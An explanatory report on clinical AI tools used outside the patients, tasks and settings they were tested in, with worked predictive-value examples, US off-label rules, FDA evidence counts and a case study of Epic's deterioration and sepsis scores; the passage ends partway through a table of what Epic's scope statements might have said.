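# Clinical AI Used Outside the Setting It Was Tested In, and What Intended-Use Statements Can Do About It

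## What a validated setting is, and how a tool leaves it unnoticed

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in data about a patient, such as a scan, heart tracing or health record, and returns something a clinician can act on, such as a risk score, an alert, a suspected finding or a suggested treatment. To build most of these tools, developers fit a model to past patients' records or images for which they already know the answer, then measure how often the model is right on cases it has not seen. A result from such a test, for example that the tool catches 80% of cases, holds for the patients, machines and hospitals included in the test.

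Clinical AI tools are often used outside the settings they were tested in. Hospitals buy software that a company tested elsewhere, and doctors try it on kinds of patients the test left out. *Misapplication* is using a tool outside its validated setting without fresh evidence that it works there. It is *silent* when neither the user nor the tool's output signals it.

Makers set limits on a tool's use mainly in writing. A tool's *intended use* is the purpose for which its maker offers it, as shown by the label, instructions and marketing. The term in European law is "intended purpose". An *intended-use statement* is the written description of what the tool is for, who should use it, on which patients, where and how. Some makers also list *out-of-scope uses*, for which the tool should not be used. Whether these texts can keep a tool within the settings where it was tested depends first on how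 precisely those settings can be described.

### The parts of a validated setting

The *validated setting* of a tool is the patients, disease, task, equipment, users, care environment and alert threshold for which researchers measured its performance. The alert threshold is the score above which the tool raises an alarm. A change in any of these seven parts is a departure, which means the published figures were measured in a different situation from the current one.

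Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, argue that nobody should call a model "validated" in general, only "validated for" particular patients in a particular place. Their example is T-MACS, a model that estimates whether patients who come to an emergency department with chest pain are having a heart attack. Its developers built and tested it in Manchester hospitals, so the evidence is right for a hospital there but of limited value to one in London. A later test in Australia and New Zealand is very useful to an Australian hospital but offers a British one very little. The model is the same in each case, but the evidence is less useful the more the tested patients differ from the hospital's own, a difference Sperrin and colleagues call a "validation gap".

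*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) collects measurements of such gaps for most of the seven parts. Patients differ even between hospitals that admit them by the same criteria. In a study of women with ovarian tumors at 17 centers in seven countries, 26% of the patients at cancer centers had a malignant tumor, against 10% at the other centers. Every model was better at telling malignant from benign tumors in the cancer centers. The study measured this by *AUC*, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random one without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 in the cancer centers and from 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere.

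Different settings can define or detect the same disease differently. Across 27 studies of models that predict delirium, researchers used some ten methods of detecting it, and some checked once while others checked more than once a day, so the recorded frequency of delirium varied widely. When seven expert radiologists labeled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, all seven agreed on only 52. A model trained on one group's labels may therefore appear more or less accurate when tested against another's.

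A model's accuracy can depend on the equipment that produced its images. Researchers trained a model to find hip fractures on X-rays, and it reached an AUC of 0.78 on test images. The AUC dropped to 0.67 when they compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls. It dropped to 0.52, which is close to guessing, when they also matched the patients on scanner model, scanner manufacturer and the priority of the order. Much of the model's apparent skill came from cues about how the hospital had handled the patient, and the scanner cues would be missing at a hospital that uses one scanner for everyone.

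A tool's users matter because they often supply its input. Among 2,407 women with ovarian tumors whom 40 clinicians examined, the share recorded as taking hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on the clinician. A later survey found that the clinicians disagreed on what counted as hormonal therapy, and that those with high rates had asked more thoroughly. Van Calster and colleagues add that a model fitted to carelessly measured data can perform worse on data measured with more care.

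Moving a model to a different care environment tends to change several things at once. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* describes a case in which researchers took a model from specialist referral centers (*tertiary* hospitals) to a general (*secondary*) hospital setting. The patients there were older and had more risk factors such as diabetes, but fewer of them had the outcome in question, and the model severely overestimated their risk. In the same review, 23 of 50 studies did not describe the population their model was intended for, so a reader could not tell whether a given hospital fell within it.

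The task and the threshold are the parts of a validated setting that people change on purpose. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after major heart surgery, so surgeons who want to use it for other heart procedures need a separate test of that use. A threshold ties a score to an action. If a urologist suggests a biopsy whenever a model puts the risk of dangerous prostate cancer at 10% or more, a model that overestimates this risk will lead to many needless biopsies, however well it ranks the patients.

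The setting also changes over time, even when nobody decides to change it. In 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, EuroSCORE at first predicted a death rate of 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By the end it predicted 7.6%, while 2.8% died. Its AUC showed no steady decline, so it still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, even though it came to predict nearly three times as many deaths as occurred.

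Van Calster and colleagues conclude from evidence like this that no model is ever truly validated, since good results in dozens of hospitals cannot guarantee good results in the next one. Sperrin and colleagues are more permissive. They think that a careful test on the development data can be enough if those data already represent the intended patients, and that a new hospital may not need a full new study if earlier ones covered sufficiently similar places. But both views tie validation to a place and date, and both allow that some departures from the tested setting are much larger than others. Moving a tool to a similar hospital across town is a small departure, and moving it from adults to newborns is a large one. The tool may still work after a departure, but nobody knows yet whether it does, and somebody should find out through *local validation*, a test on the hospital's own patients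 before or during use.

### What the performance figures measure

Four performance measures come up often. *Sensitivity* is the share of affected patients that a tool flags, and *specificity* is the share of unaffected patients that it leaves unflagged. Both depend on the alert threshold. A lower threshold flags more patients who have the condition, but also more who don't. The *AUC* summarizes how well the model ranks patients across all possible thresholds, so it is useful for comparing models but less so for interpreting any one alert. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Clinicians want to know this when they see an alert, but of the four measures it transfers worst to new settings.

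*Calibration*, by contrast, is the agreement between the risks a model predicts and how often the outcome occurs. The problem with EuroSCORE was its calibration. According to Van Calster and colleagues, calibration usually worsens more than ranking when a model is used in a new place or a later year.

Developers normally begin with *internal validation*, which tests a model on the same population that supplied the development data. *External validation* tests it on patients from places or periods not used to build it. Performance can be much worse in external validation. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in outside data. About a third of the fall came from the outside patients being more alike, which makes them harder to rank. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part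 1)*, a guide in the medical journal *BMJ*, warns that "validation" has no settled meaning and that readers may wrongly assume a "validated" model is approved for use in care.

### One invented tool in three situations

In this invented example, a program reads chest X-rays and puts a red box on the screen when it detects signs of a certain lung disease. Its makers tested it at a specialist chest clinic, where 20% of patients have the disease, and found a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Out of 1,000 patients at the clinic, 200 have the disease, and the program flags 160 of them. It also flags 80 of the 800 who do not. So 160 of the 240 flagged patients have the disease, a positive predictive value of 67%.

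A company then offers the program for routine check-ups, where 2% of people have the disease. Suppose that sensitivity and specificity hold up perfectly. Now 20 people in 1,000 are ill and the program flags 16 of them, but it also flags 98 of the 980 who are well. Only 16 of 114 red boxes are right, or 14%. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

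where *prevalence* is the share of patients who have the disease. When the disease is rare, the well outnumber the ill so heavily that even a small error rate among them swamps the true alarms.

Assuming that specificity stays the same is optimistic. If many people at the check-ups have old lung scars that resemble the disease, specificity might fall to 80%. The program would then flag 196 people without the disease, and 16 of its 212 red boxes would be correct.

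| Situation | Ill, per 1,000 | Ill and flagged | Well but flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest clinic: 20% ill, specificity 90% | 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| Check-ups: 2% ill, specificity 90% | 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Check-ups: 2% ill, specificity 80% | 20 | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |

The screen shows the same red box in the same corner in all three situations, so the doctor can't tell from it that two in three boxes were right at the clinic and one in thirteen is right here.

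A practice that followed up every red box and kept count would soon suspect something, because five false alarms in a row have a 1-in-240 chance at the chest clinic and about a one-in-two chance at the check-ups. The fall from 14% to 7.5% is much harder to spot by experience alone. A fall in sensitivity is harder still to notice, because no red box prompts anyone to look again at a missed case. If the program caught only half of the ill people at the check-ups, ten ill people in every thousand checked would go home with a clean result.

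The shift in prevalence is realistic. In the ovarian study, the malignancy rate was 26% at cancer centers and 10% at other centers. A tool with the same sensitivity and specificity in both settings would have a positive predictive value of 74% at the cancer centers and 47% at the others.

### Wrong patient, wrong task, wrong role

The red box at the check-ups is a case of the *wrong patient*, in which the tool does the job its makers tested but on people outside the tested group. Age, pregnancy, ethnicity, an earlier operation or a lower risk of disease can put a patient outside that group.

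A doctor may use a tool on the right kind of patient but for the *wrong task*, meaning a question it wasn't tested to answer. For example, a doctor might see no red box and conclude that the whole X-ray is normal, although the program checks for only one disease and not for a broken rib or a tumor.

The *wrong role* is harder to notice, because the patient, image and disease can all match the test while the output is given a different weight in the decision. *Triage* software sorts cases by urgency, for instance by moving a worrying scan to the top of a radiologist's reading list. If a triage tool misses one case in five, those scans keep their usual place in the queue and a radiologist still reads them. If the ward treats the same output as a diagnosis, the patients the tool missed may get no treatment. Software can check a patient's recorded age or the make of a scanner, but not what a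 doctor concludes from an alert.

### How tools travel, and what American law allows

Hospitals that help build a tool share it with research partners elsewhere, who may begin using it before anyone has measured how well it works on their patients. Companies also sell tools to whoever will buy them, and Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, describe clearance in the United States as a passport for sales in countries less able to check products themselves. Enthusiastic clinicians extend a tool's use further when they find it helpful with some patients and try it on others.

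On these routes, American law generally lets a doctor use an authorized tool off-label but bars its maker from promoting that use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical devices, including software, for sale for stated purposes, and *off-label use* is use for a purpose or patient group that the authorization does not cover. Under the federal statute, whose official text is in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Practice of medicine* (2024), nothing in the device law limits a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device to a patient "for any condition or disease" within a legitimate relationship of care. The section's closing sentence, which OpenJurist's *21 USC 396* reproduces, keeps in force any existing ban on promoting unapproved uses.

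Off-label use is common for both drugs and devices, according to *FDA Medical Communications and Intended Use* (Klasmeier, 2023), a law-journal article by a lawyer who had acted for an industry group. The article counts use in other patient populations as off-label. ECRI, a patient-safety organization, stresses that off-label use is neither improper nor illegal in itself, and that the term means only that the FDA has not evaluated the product in that context.

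The federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR) defines a device's intended uses as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for its label. The law firm Foley & Lardner explains that regulators may infer that intent from labels, promotional claims, advertising and any other relevant source. A cautious label therefore does not protect a company whose sales staff promote broader uses. Firms may still send doctors scientific information on an unapproved use under the conditions set out in the FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information*. RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications* reports that the agency objects when firms encourage an unapproved use through persuasive techniques unrelated to the scientific content.

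An American intended-use statement, then, mostly restrains the company. It informs doctors, but they remain free to disregard it. Off-label use and misapplication also do not always coincide. A children's hospital that tests an adult tool thoroughly on its own patients before using it is off-label, but it has evidence for that use. A hospital that uses a tool on-label, for "adults", may still be misapplying it if its patients differ greatly from the adults in the test. Some clinical software never goes through device review, including much of what comes inside health-record systems, for which a separate US rule once relied on *model cards* (short standard documents giving a model's purpose, limits, training data and performance). Fihn, Saria and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Settings*, argue that AI software needs retesting and recalibration when a hospital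 installs it and periodically afterwards, whether or not it is regulated.

### How much evidence stands behind authorized devices

A label can be no more exact than the evidence behind it. By September 2026 the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had reached 1,614, according to Mesko (2026) in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA has pointed out that the list is not exhaustive. The agency cleared 1,553 of the devices by the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Another 40 came through De Novo review, for novel devices of low to moderate risk, and 21 through premarket approval, the strictest route, which requires clinical evidence. The 510(k) route normally needs no new clinical trial, but it is still a hurdle. In September 2026 the FDA refused a partial exemption that the Australian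 company Harrison.ai had sought for radiology AI, as 康 (2026) reported in *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the public FDA documents for all 903 devices listed in August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24%), and did not specify either way for 180. An earlier count of 521 devices, summarized in Health Imaging's *Nearly half of FDA cleared AI medical devices have not been validated*, found that 43% had no published clinical validation data, so the proportion without reported clinical validation seems fairly stable.

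Even for the 505 studies, the documents give little detail about the validated setting. They list 193 as *retrospective* (run on data already in the files), 41 as *prospective* (on patients whom researchers enrolled and followed forward) and 12 as randomized trials, and give no design for the other 259. They include sensitivity for 183 devices, AUC for 82 and a breakdown of patients by age for 117. A hospital usually can't find out from the public file whether a tool works in people over 80.

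Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for more demanding evidence and found much less of it. Of the 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025, they could link 34 to registered trials. Twelve of those devices had posted results, and three were tested in trials that mainly measured patient outcomes, such as death, serious illness or readmission. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but three of the registered trials. The trials almost always excluded children, and five of the twelve heart-device trials excluded pregnant women.

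The gap between 505 and 34 comes mostly from how a study is defined. Windecker and colleagues count running software on a few hundred stored scans as a clinical performance study, and companies usually don't register such studies. Abulibdeh and colleagues also concede that they would have missed unregistered and unpublished studies, and that they had no comparison with devices that do not use AI, which may be no better off. Their count means that, for nearly all of the 1,323 devices, a doctor cannot look up a registered trial and see which patients it enrolled, but it does not show that the devices are untested.

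Recall rates give a weak sign that thin evidence leads to trouble. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the same 903 devices and found that makers had recalled 2.6% of those with a reported clinical study and 7.8% of those without one. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that among 950 devices, the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for those without reported validation. These are associations based on few recalled devices (43 in one study, 60 in the other). Hardware also makes them harder to interpret, since devices that combine software with equipment had a recall rate of 12.1% in Ren and colleagues' data, against 2.1% for software alone.

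The most common type of problem, reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, was usage, a category that covers failure to use the software as the manufacturer expected. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems may arise when people use a device in situations unlike its original setting. This is conjecture, since the category also includes handling errors and a count of recalls cannot separate the two.

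For each individual case, we can ask what researchers had tested and on whom, how the tool reached other patients, tasks or roles, and what its maker had by then written about its scope. We can also ask what happened to patients, how anyone found out, and whether a label, warning or technical limit changed what clinicians did. That last effect is hard to establish, because a misuse that a label prevented leaves no incident to report.

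## Epic's deterioration and sepsis scores in hospitals and patients they were not tested on

Epic Systems sells the electronic health-record software that many of the largest American hospitals use. The software includes prediction scores that Epic built from past patients' records, so a hospital that already has Epic can start using one without buying a separate product, and often without FDA review. Two of these scores reached hundreds of hospitals before any independent team published a test of them. The *Deterioration Index* estimates how likely a hospital patient is to get worse, and the *Epic Sepsis Model* estimates the risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs.

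### The Deterioration Index in the first COVID-19 wave

*Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) reports that Epic built the index from more than 130,000 hospitalizations at three healthcare organizations between 2012 and 2016. Every 15 minutes, the software computes a score from 0 to 100 using the patient's age and latest vital signs, nursing assessments and laboratory results. A higher score means a higher risk that within the next 12 to 38 hours the patient will die or will need resuscitation, intensive care or a rapid response team (staff called urgently to a ward patient whose condition is worsening). By then, Epic had not made public the details of the patients, the model's parameters or its accuracy, and no peer-reviewed paper had reported how well the index worked in any group of patients.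 Two physicians wrote in Undark (2021) that doctors could see the list of inputs and a rough weight for each, but not the underlying data or calculations.

Epic's validation did not cover patients with COVID-19, because its data ended more than three years before the disease appeared. Hospitals still had reasons to try the index on these patients. Some declined very quickly, hospitals feared running out of intensive-care beds, and several of the index's inputs, such as breathing rate and oxygen saturation, are directly relevant to a lung disease.

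Epic encouraged this use. Its April 22 announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020), quoted a physician at one customer who credited the model with "helping save lives". Epic wrote that it had enlisted Stanford Health Care and other organizations to validate the model for COVID-19, and that many hospitals had finished their own validation and were already using it on these patients, but gave no results from these validations. A month later, Epic (2020) announced that 21 organizations were using the model for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients and that a study at six health systems had shown it to be effective.

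The only figures in the May announcement came from one customer, Parkview Health. There, 75% of hospitalized patients with a score in the middle zone eventually went to intensive care. In more than 40% of cases where a patient needed a ventilator, the model had shown a high risk more than three hours ahead. A hospital could not work out the index's accuracy from these two numbers, because they leave out patients who scored high and recovered on the ward. They also imply that the model gave no such warning in up to 60% of ventilator cases. Parkview's chief medical information officer said hospitals did the best they could with the numbers they had. KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* summarized reporting from April 2020 that dozens of hospitals were using the index on COVID-19 patients while many were still struggling to validate it.

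Between January and April 2021, the news site MedCity News asked 80 hospitals about the tools they had used in the pandemic. Reuter reported the answers in *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models*. Of the 26 hospitals that replied, 12 had used machine learning or automated decision systems, with larger and academic hospitals doing so more often. Stanford and Santa Clara County Medical Center started with Epic's index and then developed their own models for COVID-19. UC San Francisco Health, Duke Health and Dignity Health chose not to use any risk-prediction models in their pandemic response. Duke's chief officer for data quality explained that conditions were changing so fast that a model suited to one month might not suit the next. LAC+USC Medical Center, a large public hospital in Los Angeles, also did not use prediction models, despite an alarming surge of cases.

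Well-staffed institutions looked at the same lack of evidence and reached opposite decisions. Because 54 hospitals did not answer the survey, it can't show how common either decision was. Most of the hospitals that replied did not tell patients whether a model was used in their care.

### Michigan's test of the index

In March 2020, Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, forecast that even in the best case it would have three times as many patients as its 1,000 beds could hold. It planned a field hospital in an indoor running track for stable patients who still needed care, and two weeks before the planned opening it settled on Epic's deterioration index to select them. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the committee responsible for such tools, told Reuters that the index was the best option available at the time, although Epic had not developed it for COVID-19.

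Michigan's researchers then tested the index on 392 hospital stays by adults admitted with COVID-19 between March 9 and May 20, 2020, excluding patients who went straight to intensive care. In 103 of these stays (26%), the patient later needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The hospital had calculated the index for every patient since late 2018, but clinicians did not see the scores, so the scores could not have influenced the care that the researchers were trying to predict.

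The index had an AUC of 0.79. It ranked patients by risk about equally well among Black and white patients and among men and women, but the sample was too small to rule out bias. The researchers then looked for scores that a doctor could act on. Patients who reached 68.8 at any point made up 14% of the group, and 74% of them deteriorated, typically 24 hours after first reaching that score. But the sensitivity at this threshold was only 39%, so more than 60 of the 103 patients who deteriorated never reached it beforehand. Of those who did, a quarter deteriorated within about an hour and a half. No threshold had both a high predictive value and a high sensitivity.

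The field hospital instead needed to identify patients who would *not* deteriorate. The team looked at 286 patients who were still in the hospital after 48 hours and had not yet deteriorated. In this group the AUC was 0.65. Of the patients whose score had stayed below 37.9 for those two days, 90% did not deteriorate during the rest of their stay. This 90% is the *negative predictive value*, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the outcome.

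Among patients with low scores, 90% avoided deterioration, compared with 81% of all 286 patients, so a low score lowered a patient's estimated risk from about 19% to about 10%. The hospital would have moved low-scoring patients to a running track, away from its equipment and specialists, where about one in ten would have become critically ill. "Is that enough to make a decision on?" Singh told Reuter. "We didn't think so." His team wrote that the decision to step down a patient's care should not rest on the index alone, but they did not reject the use outright. Singh said the hospital would have considered it if patients had far outnumbered beds, but the surge never reached that point.

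The number of patients behind the 90% is also uncertain. The paper reports a low-risk group of 14 patients, or 13%, but 14 is only 5% of 286. The 91% sensitivity reported for the same threshold implies a group of about 50, five of whom deteriorated. Both numbers are small, and the researchers chose both thresholds using the same patients on whom they measured the thresholds' performance, which tends to overstate it. They called for tests of the thresholds at other hospitals, but by then health systems were already using the index in conflicting ways and with widely differing thresholds.

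COVID-19 did little harm to the index's ability to rank patients by risk. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (Cummings, 2021) compared the index with a model called PICTURE at the same hospital. The index had an AUC of 0.763 in ordinary ward patients from 2019 and 0.803 in patients with COVID-19. PICTURE did better in both groups, with AUCs of 0.819 and 0.849, but its developers had trained it on Michigan patients, which gave it an advantage. Extending the index to patients with COVID-19 therefore seems to have gone well. Using it to clear patients for a field hospital, instead of to spot patients in danger, went less well. The wrong role mattered more than the wrong patient, but hospitals could not have known this in April 2020.

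### The Sepsis Model and its 2021 validation

Sepsis is hard to recognize early, and one in three patients who die in a hospital has it. In 2018, Epic released the first version of its Sepsis Model, which it says calculates "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis". Epic built and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. By 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it.

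The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes two weaknesses in the outcome Epic used to build the model. Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis, and billing practice differs between hospitals and departments. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. So the model learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognize sepsis, although hospitals most want help with the cases clinicians miss.

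A Michigan team that included Singh and Andrew Wong published the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They reviewed about 38,500 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019, using a definition of sepsis closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations (7%), and the model's AUC was 0.63.

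*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, from Fierce Healthcare, reports that at a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model raised an alert for 18% of all hospitalized patients. About 6,900 hospitalizations produced an alert, and about 840 of those patients had sepsis. Another 1,700 or so patients with sepsis triggered no alert. Staff who responded only to the first alert for each patient would have had to examine eight people to find one case.

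Epic disputed the study. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's statement that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to cast a wide net, and that doctors and nurses on a ward would need a higher one. A higher threshold would reduce the number of alerts, but it can only lower the sensitivity from 33%, and the AUC, which covers every threshold, would stay at 0.63. Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Those patients are 7% of the 2,552 with sepsis, a figure the researchers had cited as evidence that the model added little.

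In correspondence described in Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, Epic objected that the team had not calibrated the model for its own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had failed to acknowledge two published studies of the product. The objection about the definition is the strongest. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over when sepsis starts and how to identify it. Calibrating a score to match local risk does not change the order in which it ranks patients. Changing that order requires retraining, in which the developer fits the model again on new data.

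Michigan's result fell near the middle of a wide range in later tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies with 922,754 patients or stays and finds an AUC of 0.65. Nearly all of the variation between the results reflected real differences rather than chance. At some hospitals, the first version matched or came close to Epic's own figures. Every hospital received the same fixed formula, so a buyer in 2019 could not tell how well the model would work there without testing it on its own patients.

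### When the patients changed

Hospitals also used the Sepsis Model on patients with COVID-19, though in this case nobody had decided to extend its use. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts across four health systems before and after each one's first COVID-19 case. Between three weeks before that case and three weeks after it, the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35% because the hospitals had canceled planned surgery, yet daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

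The researchers did not check how many of these alerts were correct. Patients were sicker on average, so some of the increase was probably appropriate. But many hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection, and that response may not suit a patient with a virus. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

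Nurses notice an increase in alerts during a shift, so the hospital could act on it within weeks. The low sensitivity found in the 2021 validation dated from before the pandemic, but it came to light only when researchers went back through a year of records.

### Scores that depend on clinicians' own orders

The first Sepsis Model used antibiotics as an input. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the likely reasons for its poor results. Suppose a patient develops a fever at 8 a.m. At 10 a.m. a doctor suspects an infection and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The score rises at 10:15 and triggers an alert. At 2 p.m. the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who counts back from 2 p.m. will record a correct alert with nearly four hours' warning, even though the doctor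 was already treating the suspected infection when the alert arrived.

Health records contain many traces of this kind, because clinicians order more tests and take measurements more often when they are worried. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models that used only administrative data and records of the care team's activity, without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, did nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

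Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), whose results Yang and colleagues report, found that Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.62 when they used every score from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they kept only scores from before the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. This suggests that the model was somewhat useful for ranking patients only after doctors had begun to act.

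Yang and colleagues caution that cutting off the later scores also changes which patients and moments are in the sample, so the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47 can't be attributed to clinicians' judgment. They also distinguish a score's reliance on clinicians' suspicions from ordinary data leakage, in which a test uses information that would not have been available at the time. A doctor's order at 10 a.m. is already in the record at 10:15, so a check for leakage finds nothing wrong. A score that reflects clinicians' suspicions may still help to sort patients whom they already suspect of having sepsis, but it can't be expected to give the first warning.

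A validated setting also includes the habits of a hospital's doctors and nurses, such as which tests they order, how early and for whom. If a model relies on those habits, a hospital with too few staff to order tests promptly will get its alerts later than the hospital that supplied the data. Understaffed hospitals may also be the ones that most need a warning.

### Retraining on local data

In November 2022 Epic released a second version of the Sepsis Model. The first was a regression formula with the same weights at every hospital. The second combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can train it on its own past patients before switching it on. Epic also stopped using billing codes to define sepsis. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the second version learns to predict Sepsis-3, a consensus clinical definition that requires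 a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. The inputs still include medications given and procedures, so the new version still draws on clinicians' actions.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. Each system had trained the model on its own patients. To compare the four versions fairly, the researchers found the score at which each version caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

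| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

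The new version did better than the first at every site and threshold. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 in the same patients. The new version also performed much better before clinicians acted. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis), the new version's AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.90.

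Retraining and a better definition of sepsis together appear to have fixed much of what was wrong. It is unclear how much of the gain came from retraining alone. All four systems had trained the model locally, so there was no version without local training to compare against, and Epic had changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis in the same release.

The table also shows that one hospital's alert threshold is a poor guide to another's. A threshold of 14 at Michigan achieved the same result as 37 at Emory. Using Emory's threshold at Michigan would have missed many more cases, and using Michigan's at Emory would have produced many more alerts. The model performed worse at the two sites that each consisted of a single academic referral center, where patients are more complicated and sepsis more often begins after admission.

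The last row of the table affects what the 60% sensitivity means. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count has come back, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that window. At Michigan this removed 30% of the cases. Of all the patients with sepsis there, the model caught about 42% in advance. Many of the excluded patients arrived already ill, so no prediction could have given much notice, but a hospital that reads "60% sensitivity" in a summary might not realize that the figure leaves them out.

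False alarms remained common. Staff would have to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but would not make each one more likely to be right. The study did not measure whether patients lived longer.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* warns that many evaluations judge a model by each patient's highest score, although clinicians must judge each score as it arrives. In the data from the four systems, the AUC at Michigan falls from 0.82 per visit to 0.75 when each score is evaluated on whether it predicted sepsis within the next four hours.

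Two hospitals that have trained the model on their own patients now run different models under the same name, so a published test from one is weaker evidence for the other than it would be if both ran the same model. Each hospital needs to run its own test and repeat it when its patients or its doctors' habits change, and not every hospital has the staff for that. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

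### The written scope of the two scores

Epic described what its scores were for in documents it calls model briefs. Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, compare these briefs to a drug's package insert. In March 2021 they read the briefs for 12 of Epic's most widely adopted models, including the Deterioration Index and the Sepsis Model, and checked them against 220 reporting items from 15 published guidelines.

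All 12 briefs described how clinicians should use the model, who should use it and why. They gave much less information about its limits. Four described a test on outside patients, five gave a sensitivity, one gave a specificity and none gave a margin of error for its accuracy figures. At most one contained warnings about when to stop using the model. The reviewers marked generously, giving credit for explaining how to test a model in a new setting even when a brief only referred the customer to a support representative.

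These briefs were for Epic's customers. When accused of secrecy in 2021, the company pointed out that administrators could see the Sepsis Model's full formula on their own systems and find its accuracy figures on UserWeb, a site for customers. Its COVID-19 advice for the Deterioration Index was in a white paper for the "Epic community". Lu's team could not reprint passages from the briefs because of copyright. An outside researcher, a patient or a doctor at a hospital considering the software had only the announcements of April and May 2020 and some press coverage. A federal rule later required vendors to disclose such information to users of these scores, but in 2020 Epic could choose whether to disclose it.

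So neither score had a public statement of scope that anyone could compare with a hospital's use of it. Epic could have written a good one from facts it already had, without revealing the formulas. The table below shows what it might have contained.

| | Deterioration Index | Sepsis Model, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence behind it | Hospitalizations at three organizations, 2012–2016 | 405,000 encounters; hospitals' billing codes identified the sepsis cases |
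| Intended use | Drawing staff's attention to ward patients who may need more care | Prompting staff to examine a patient for sepsis |
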